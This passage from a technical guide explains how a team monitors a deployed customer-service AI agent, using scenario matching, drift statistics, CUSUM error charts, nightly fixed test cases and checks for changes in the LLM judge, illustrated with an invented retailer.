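Reviewers can read only a small part of the traffic, so Song uses a program to compare every live conversation with the list of known scenarios. Each scenario covers many test cases. For example, the $40 kettle is one case of the scenario "Damaged item, within the refund window, refund tool fails."

The program first checks recorded facts, such as what triggered the conversation, which tools the agent called and how it ended. If these aren't enough to determine a match, it compares the text using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns so that similar texts get similar numbers. The facts must come first because conversations with similar wording can require different outcomes, as with the $200 and $201 kettles.

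If a conversation matches a scenario, the program grades it against that scenario's expected outcome. The retailer can then compare live and test results for the same scenario. For example, if the agent handles damaged goods correctly in 98% of trials but in only 91% of reviewed live conversations, the test cases for that scenario are probably too easy, and the simulated customer may be too helpful.

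A conversation that resembles no scenario may contain a fluent answer to a question the agent was never meant to handle. Song groups these conversations by similarity and gives the large groups to experts. If the retailer's program leaves 1,200 conversations unmatched in a week and 90 of them ask about a recalled kettle, the team finds the gap within days. A random sample of 400 from the 20,000 would include about two of the 90, which a reviewer might easily take for isolated questions.

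When a conversation has gone wrong, the team still has to decide what to change. Song checks whether a written rule covers the situation and whether a scenario tests it. For the retailer, the answers might lead to these changes:

| Finding | What has to change |
|---|---|
| The agent promises a refund after a tool error, although a rule forbids this and the suite tests it | Code or instructions |
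| The agent guesses about the recalled kettle because no document mentions the recall | Documents |
| Nobody can tell whether the 30 days start when a parcel reaches the pickup point or when the customer collects it | Policy |
| The agent refunds the wrong card on an order paid with two cards; a rule covers this but no test does | Suite, then code or instructions |

Engineers usually get all four, and their quickest response is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. For the pickup point, the engineer would be making a policy decision without the authority to make it. For the recall, the agent would give the right answer, but staff who rely on the documents would not.

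The version that made the promise after a tool error had passed the suite's test for that failure before its release. The failure may be rare enough not to appear in five trials, in which case the team should run more. Or real customers may press harder for a promise than the simulated customer does.

The order with two cards needs a new test as well as a repair. Song keeps the new case in the small set that runs on every change while engineers work on the repair. Once the fix is in place, the case becomes a permanent part of the full release suite.

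Song leaves a finding unassessed, instead of guessing, when the trace doesn't contain enough evidence to show what happened. If the retailer has many unassessed findings, its host program probably isn't recording enough. For example, it might save the agent's request to the refund tool but not the tool's reply.

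## Detecting drift and finding its cause

A version of the agent that did well in its first month can do worse in its sixth, even if nobody on the invented retailer's team has changed it. Before the team can repair this drift, it has to find out which of four things has changed.

Customers may start asking about different things, such as presents in December. The right answer may change while the questions stay the same, as when the company shortens its returns window. The agent may change through a model update, an edit to its instructions or a renamed field in the order database. The LLM judge that grades live conversations may also change, which moves the scores even though customers get the same service.

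*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that older research on drift usually dealt with changes in the inputs or the right answers. In a deployed system, the language model, its document search, its tools and its refusal rules can also drift.

### What customers ask

A bank finds out only months later which borrowers fail to repay. In the meantime, it checks whether today's applicants still resemble the ones on whom it built its scoring model. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the formula for the most widely used measure, the population stability index:

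index = sum over all categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 50% of the retailer's conversations in October are about kitchenware, 30% about furniture and 20% about toys. By late November the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Furniture adds nothing to the index, which comes to

(0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) + (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063

By custom, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The retailer would therefore get no alarm, although questions about toys have grown by half. Du Pisanie and colleagues also discuss three alternatives, and one of them does flag this shift:

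| Measure | How it works | Result | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability index | The formula above | 0.063 | 0.1 |
| Weighted effect size | Divides each change by the category's standard deviation, then averages | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Largest relative change | Takes the category that changed most for its size | 50% | The company chooses |
| Overlap | Adds up the smaller of the two shares in each category | 90% | None suggested |

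The largest relative change is the easiest measure to explain to a manager, but it is too sensitive to changes in small categories. If gift cards go from 1% of traffic to 2%, the relative change is 100%.

The usual levels for the stability index also don't account for the number of conversations or categories. If the retailer sorted a sample of 400 conversations into 60 equally common types, chance alone would produce an index of around 0.15. With three categories and all 20,000 conversations, chance would hardly ever push it above 0.001. Significance tests account for sample size, but in large samples they flag changes too small to matter. In one example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a rise in the share of men among 100,000 customers from 50% to 50.5% gives a p-value of 0.15%. The stability index also becomes infinite when a category appears that was not in the old data, so the retailer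 needs an "other" category for things like recalls.

None of these measures shows whether a shift does any harm. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in 1% of conversations about kitchenware and furniture and in 4% of those about toys. The shift then raises its overall rate of serious errors from 1.6% to 1.9%, adding 60 a week. If the agent handled toys better than anything else, the same shift would reduce the number of errors, but the index would still be 0.063.

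### Comparing the messages

Each category's share of messages stays the same when questions change only within that category, for instance when customers stop asking when a toy will arrive and start asking about its loose battery cover. A program can catch this change by comparing the embeddings of earlier and recent messages.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested a method that trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The retailer could take 1,000 messages from October and 1,000 from this week, train a classifier on half of them and test it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess and will get about 500 of the 1,000 right. It would get 540 or more right by luck less than 1% of the time. A new kind of request that makes up 8% of this week's messages is enough to produce that score, provided the classifier recognizes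 every such message.

The classifier can also rank this week's messages by the estimated probability that each is new, so that someone can read the top 20 and see what has changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest grading the system's answers to those messages, since a shift matters only if the system handles the new messages badly.

This method can miss a small new group, such as the 90 conversations a week about a recalled kettle, because even a perfect classifier would get only about 50.2% right. Song's clustering works better here, since 90 similar messages form a dense group no matter how much ordinary traffic surrounds them.

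Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, needs no classifier. A program works out how similar the messages are within each period and across the two:

discrepancy = average similarity among old messages + average similarity among new messages − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If both sets come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. To find out how large the result can be by chance, the program shuffles the old and new messages together, splits them at random into two sets and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times.

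The choice of embedding model seems to matter only moderately. In *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023), four models performed comparably, though larger ones and those trained on whole sentences tended to detect a shift sooner. But in *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023), the same discrepancy test falsely detected drift in one setup. The retailer should first run its test on pairs of random samples from the same week and count the false alarms.

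A company that can't keep its customers' messages can monitor descriptions of them instead. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes such a system in an application with hundreds of millions of users. The system recorded a few structured features of each request, and some of them also carried information about user satisfaction.

### Whether drift scores predict falling accuracy

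Experiments on this question disagree, largely because they use different kinds of drift. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) tested a model on classifying photographs that became steadily noisier, blurrier or more pixelated. The drift score closely tracked the model's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. But damaged photographs are harder for nearly any model to classify, whereas a customer who asks about a toy instead of a kettle may be just as easy to help.

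*McUDI* (2024) used data from models that predict computer failures, and the results were much worse. The number of input features that had shifted did not indicate whether a model had deteriorated. A standard test for changed distributions caught 90% of the real deteriorations in one dataset, but it also raised an alarm in nearly all the periods when the model was fine. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives a clearer example of a harmless shift, in which the inputs of a dataset about people's incomes changed substantially and the model's accuracy went up.

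Researchers at JPMorgan Chase tried to avoid such false alarms in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024). Their method estimates the model's errors and raises an alarm when the estimated errors increase, regardless of changes in the inputs. It controlled false alarms well on several real datasets even though the estimates were imperfect. At the retailer, an LLM judge could supply the estimates.

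None of these experiments involved customer-service conversations, but they suggest that when what customers ask changes, the retailer has good reason to grade more of the new conversations, but not to restore an old version of the agent.

Input measures also can't detect harm that occurs without a shift in inputs. If the returns window shrinks from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the agent, customers will send the same messages as before and the stability index will stay at zero. Customers who ask about returning an order that arrived 15 to 30 days ago will get a wrong answer.

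### Counting errors with a CUSUM chart

Human-graded conversations are better evidence. Suppose the retailer's reviewers grade 400 random conversations a week. At the usual error rate of 1.6%, they find six or seven serious errors in an average week. If the rate doubles to 3.2%, they find about 13. But a single week is weak evidence, because a week at the usual rate can easily produce ten errors and a week at the doubled rate only nine.

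A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence from one conversation to the next. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, apply it to German hospitals, where regulators who compare yearly averages may act as late as a year and a half after a problem. The chart keeps a score that starts at zero and changes with every graded conversation:

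new score = max(0, old score + weight)

To detect a doubling from 1.6% to 3.2%, the weights are

error: ln(0.032/0.016) = 0.693

clean conversation: ln(0.968/0.984) = −0.0164

One error therefore raises the score by about as much as 42 clean conversations lower it. The score keeps falling back to zero at the usual error rate, when there are about 61 clean conversations for every error, but it climbs at the doubled rate, when there are only 30. Without the floor at zero, a long run of good results would push the score far below zero, and a later decline in quality would go unnoticed until the score had climbed back up.

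At the doubled rate, the score rises by an average of 0.0063 per conversation. At that pace it would take roughly 630 conversations to reach an alarm level of 4, but in practice it takes a little over 500 because the score can't fall below zero. The table gives approximate averages for three alarm levels.

| Alarm level | Conversations needed to detect a doubling | Weeks at 400 a week | Conversations between false alarms | Weeks at 400 a week |
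|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 360 | 0.9 | 4,200 | 10 |
| 4 | 520 | 1.3 | 13,000 | 32 |
| 5 | 670 | 1.7 | 36,000 | 90 |

Each step up delays detection by only a few days but cuts false alarms to about a third. A value of 4 or 5 seems sensible for the retailer.

Individual results vary a lot around these averages, and Hubig and colleagues think it is hard to choose an alarm level from them. They recommend simulating many periods in which nothing is wrong, noting the highest score in each, and setting the alarm level so that only, say, 5% of the periods would exceed it. In their simulations, charts for small hospitals, with about seven relevant patients a year, usually missed deteriorations.

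In *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues calculated exact figures for a similar chart designed to detect a rise from 1% to 2.5%, which raises a false alarm about once in 29,000 items. They also recommend restarting the score halfway to the alarm level after a repair. This brings the next alarm sooner if the repair didn't work, and makes false alarms only slightly more common.

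A single chart for all traffic can miss a fault that affects only part of it. Suppose errors double in a category that makes up a tenth of the retailer's conversations. The overall rate rises only from 1.6% to 1.76%, and the score still tends to fall. The team could chart each of the ten categories separately, but each chart would get only 40 graded conversations a week and take about 13 weeks to detect the doubling. It makes sense to keep separate charts for the few categories where errors do the most harm and to grade extra conversations there.

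The mix of requests also affects the chart. If more toy questions raise the overall error rate to 1.9%, false alarms become roughly three times as frequent, even though the agent handles every kind of question as well as before. Charts of surgical results have the same problem when surgeons take on sicker patients, so the charts in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* give each case a weight that depends on its risk. For a toy question, with an expected error rate of 4%, an error would add 0.654 to the chart's running total and a clean conversation would subtract 0.039. For a kitchenware question, with an expected rate of 1%, the figures would be 0.683 and 0.010.

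Seasons cause similar trouble. The retailer should compare December's requests with last December's as well as with November's, or it will get the same alarm every year. Last year's figures are only a rough standard, because the retailer's products and policies will have changed since then.

False alarms add up across measures, as they do across release gates. If the retailer tests 40 measures a week at the usual 5% level, at least one will produce a false alarm in 87% of weeks. Rabanser and colleagues use the standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This brings the weekly chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, but real changes take longer to detect. Having fewer alarms is often better. Most of the 40 measures could go on a dashboard for people to check after an alarm on another measure.

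Late results are harder to deal with. Repeat contacts take two weeks to count, and reviewers may fall behind. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a language model. In question-answering tests, this triggered the alarm considerably earlier, especially when the labeling model was more accurate. The retailer could use its LLM judge in the same way, as long as it also monitors the judge for drift.

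### Running the same cases every day

A company that rents its model may not know when the model changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew wide attention to this problem in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Part of the drop occurred because the June version was less likely to work through a problem step by step when told to. GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the same task over those months.

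Those models are now only of historical interest, and the study compared versions that the provider had openly labeled as different. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes by monitoring 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to various first words of a reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so a program compared the averages of neighboring 24-hour periods and flagged only very large jumps.

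The program flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year of observation. Fireworks had 2.2 per model per year, while OpenAI had none in a combined 6.9 years. By the rule of three, OpenAI's result is still compatible with a change to each model every two or three years. All but three of the suspected changes affected models whose weights anyone can download, so a customer might have expected them to stay the same.

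No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't show whether a change made the answers better or worse, and one of the 37 changes was probably a trivial one in how the software splits text into pieces. But the check costs about 14 cents a year per model, so it works well as a trigger for running the test suite.

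Only 23% of the hosted models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such models, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a check that doesn't need them. The check searches for inputs to which the model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another, because even a tiny change to the model can visibly alter how often it gives each one. The researchers ran this check on 131 hosted models.

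A fixed set of its own test cases would be more useful to the retailer. Running 30 cases three times each every night would cost under $3 at the three cents a trial that Bhardwaj paid. The cases, the simulated customer and the test doubles stay the same, so what real customers ask that day can't affect the result. If the agent normally passes about 86 of the 90 trials and then passes 75, it has almost certainly changed. A program should grade these cases by comparing databases and checking tool calls, so that a change in the LLM judge can't affect the result either.

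The set should include a few cases that the agent passes only some of the time. These are sensitive to small changes for the same reason that a model's borderline inputs are, while a case the agent always handles easily may keep passing until the agent has become much worse.

Test doubles hide changes in the live systems, so the retailer should also have the agent look up a few dummy orders in the real database every night.

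### Regrading old conversations

A change in the LLM judge can look like a decline in the agent's performance. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared how earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini judged the same scientific papers. The share of papers the judge would accept fell by 52 percentage points between the Claude versions and by 53 between the Gemini versions. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers.

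A newer judge can be more lenient than the one it replaces, and it is not always better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes among models that graded essays, and each made the grading either harsher or more lenient. One update of Claude Sonnet brought its scores closer to the human ones, and the next moved them further away than before. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found no robust improvement from one release of the MiniMax models to the next.

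The team can detect such a change by having the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of conversations that people have already graded. Because the conversations stay the same, any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the judge. Suppose the retailer keeps 100 good conversations and 100 bad ones. If the judge used to pass 95 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones and now passes 88 and 12, it has become stricter. With the agent's error rate still at 1.6%, the pass rate on the dashboard would fall from 93.8% to 86.8%, and a team that trusted the dashboard might restore an old version of the agent unnecessarily.

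Each conversation should be stored with the policy that applied at the time. Otherwise, if the returns window has since been cut from 30 days to 14, a judge given the current policy will fail an old conversation in which the agent correctly quoted 30 days.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, built this idea into a continuous monitor. The monitor mixes stored, human-graded items into the stream that the judge is grading and tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Li first tried the usual practice of repeating a significance test whenever a new result arrives, but this raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

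Li's monitor instead keeps a score that works like a gambler's balance. It repeatedly bets that the judge has changed, at odds that would be fair if the judge hadn't. Fair bets rarely produce a very large balance, so reaching one is good evidence of a change, however often the team checks the score. Page–Hinkley, a change detector related to the CUSUM chart, also kept false alarms down, but it detected one real change of judge only 8% of the time.

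When live scores fall, Li's program attributes the drop to the judge if the stored items have already triggered an alarm or do so within a set number of further conversations. Otherwise, it attributes the drop to the system. Li tested this with two real changes to the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the program identified the cause in all 60 runs. When the judge got stricter instructions, the program identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs with a wait of 300 conversations.

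The judge has to score the stored items often enough for their alarm to go off about as quickly as the live one. Under the rule, the team also treats the judge as the cause whenever both alarms go off close together, because the live scores are then unreliable. If the agent has got worse at the same time, the team will find out only after it has dealt with the judge.

How the team should respond to a changed judge depends on how the scores moved. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends a correction only if all the scores have moved up or down together. If the ranking of conversations has changed, the team has to regrade the old conversations with the new judge before comparing periods. If the new judge's scores no longer separate good conversations from bad ones, the team should not use them at all.

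### From an alarm to its cause

After an alarm, the team can usually narrow down the cause by checking which of the other signals have moved.

| What the team sees | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find more errors, mostly in a kind of request that has grown; the nightly cases pass as usual | Customers are asking different things | Have the agent escalate those requests until documents and tests cover them |
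| The mix of requests changes and nothing else does | A harmless shift, such as a season | Grade some of the new requests, then update the expected shares |
| The nightly cases fail more often | The agent has changed | Compare what is running with the release manifest, and restore the previous version if possible |
| The nightly cases pass, but lookups of dummy orders in the live database fail | A tool or database has changed | Call the engineers who run it, and switch off the actions that depend on it |
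| The judge's scores fall on both live and stored conversations; reviewers find no more errors than before | The judge has changed | Measure the judge's error rates again, and leave the agent alone |
| Reviewers or complaints point to more errors; every other signal is steady | The right answer has changed | Ask the policy owners and other departments what they have announced |

Two causes can coincide, especially around Christmas, so the team should run all the checks even if the first one seems to explain the alarm.

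Suppose the retailer's CUSUM chart reaches its alarm level of 4 on 14 January. The score was last at zero on 2 January, so the trouble probably began around then. Since that date, reviewers have found 22 serious errors in 700 conversations, about twice the usual number. Results from the nightly test cases and the dummy lookups are normal. Returns make up more of the traffic than in December, as they do every January. The judge can't have caused the increase, because people graded these conversations.

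The team then reads the 22 errors. In 12 of them, the agent refused to take back a Christmas present after 30 days, because nobody had told the team that the marketing department had offered a longer return window by email. The team adds the offer to the documents, corrects the test cases and searches the traces since Christmas for other customers the agent turned away.

The reviewers counted these 12 refusals as errors only because the customers quoted the email. If the customers had accepted the refusals, reviewers who relied on the company's documents would have marked the conversations as correct, and the chart would not have reached the alarm level.
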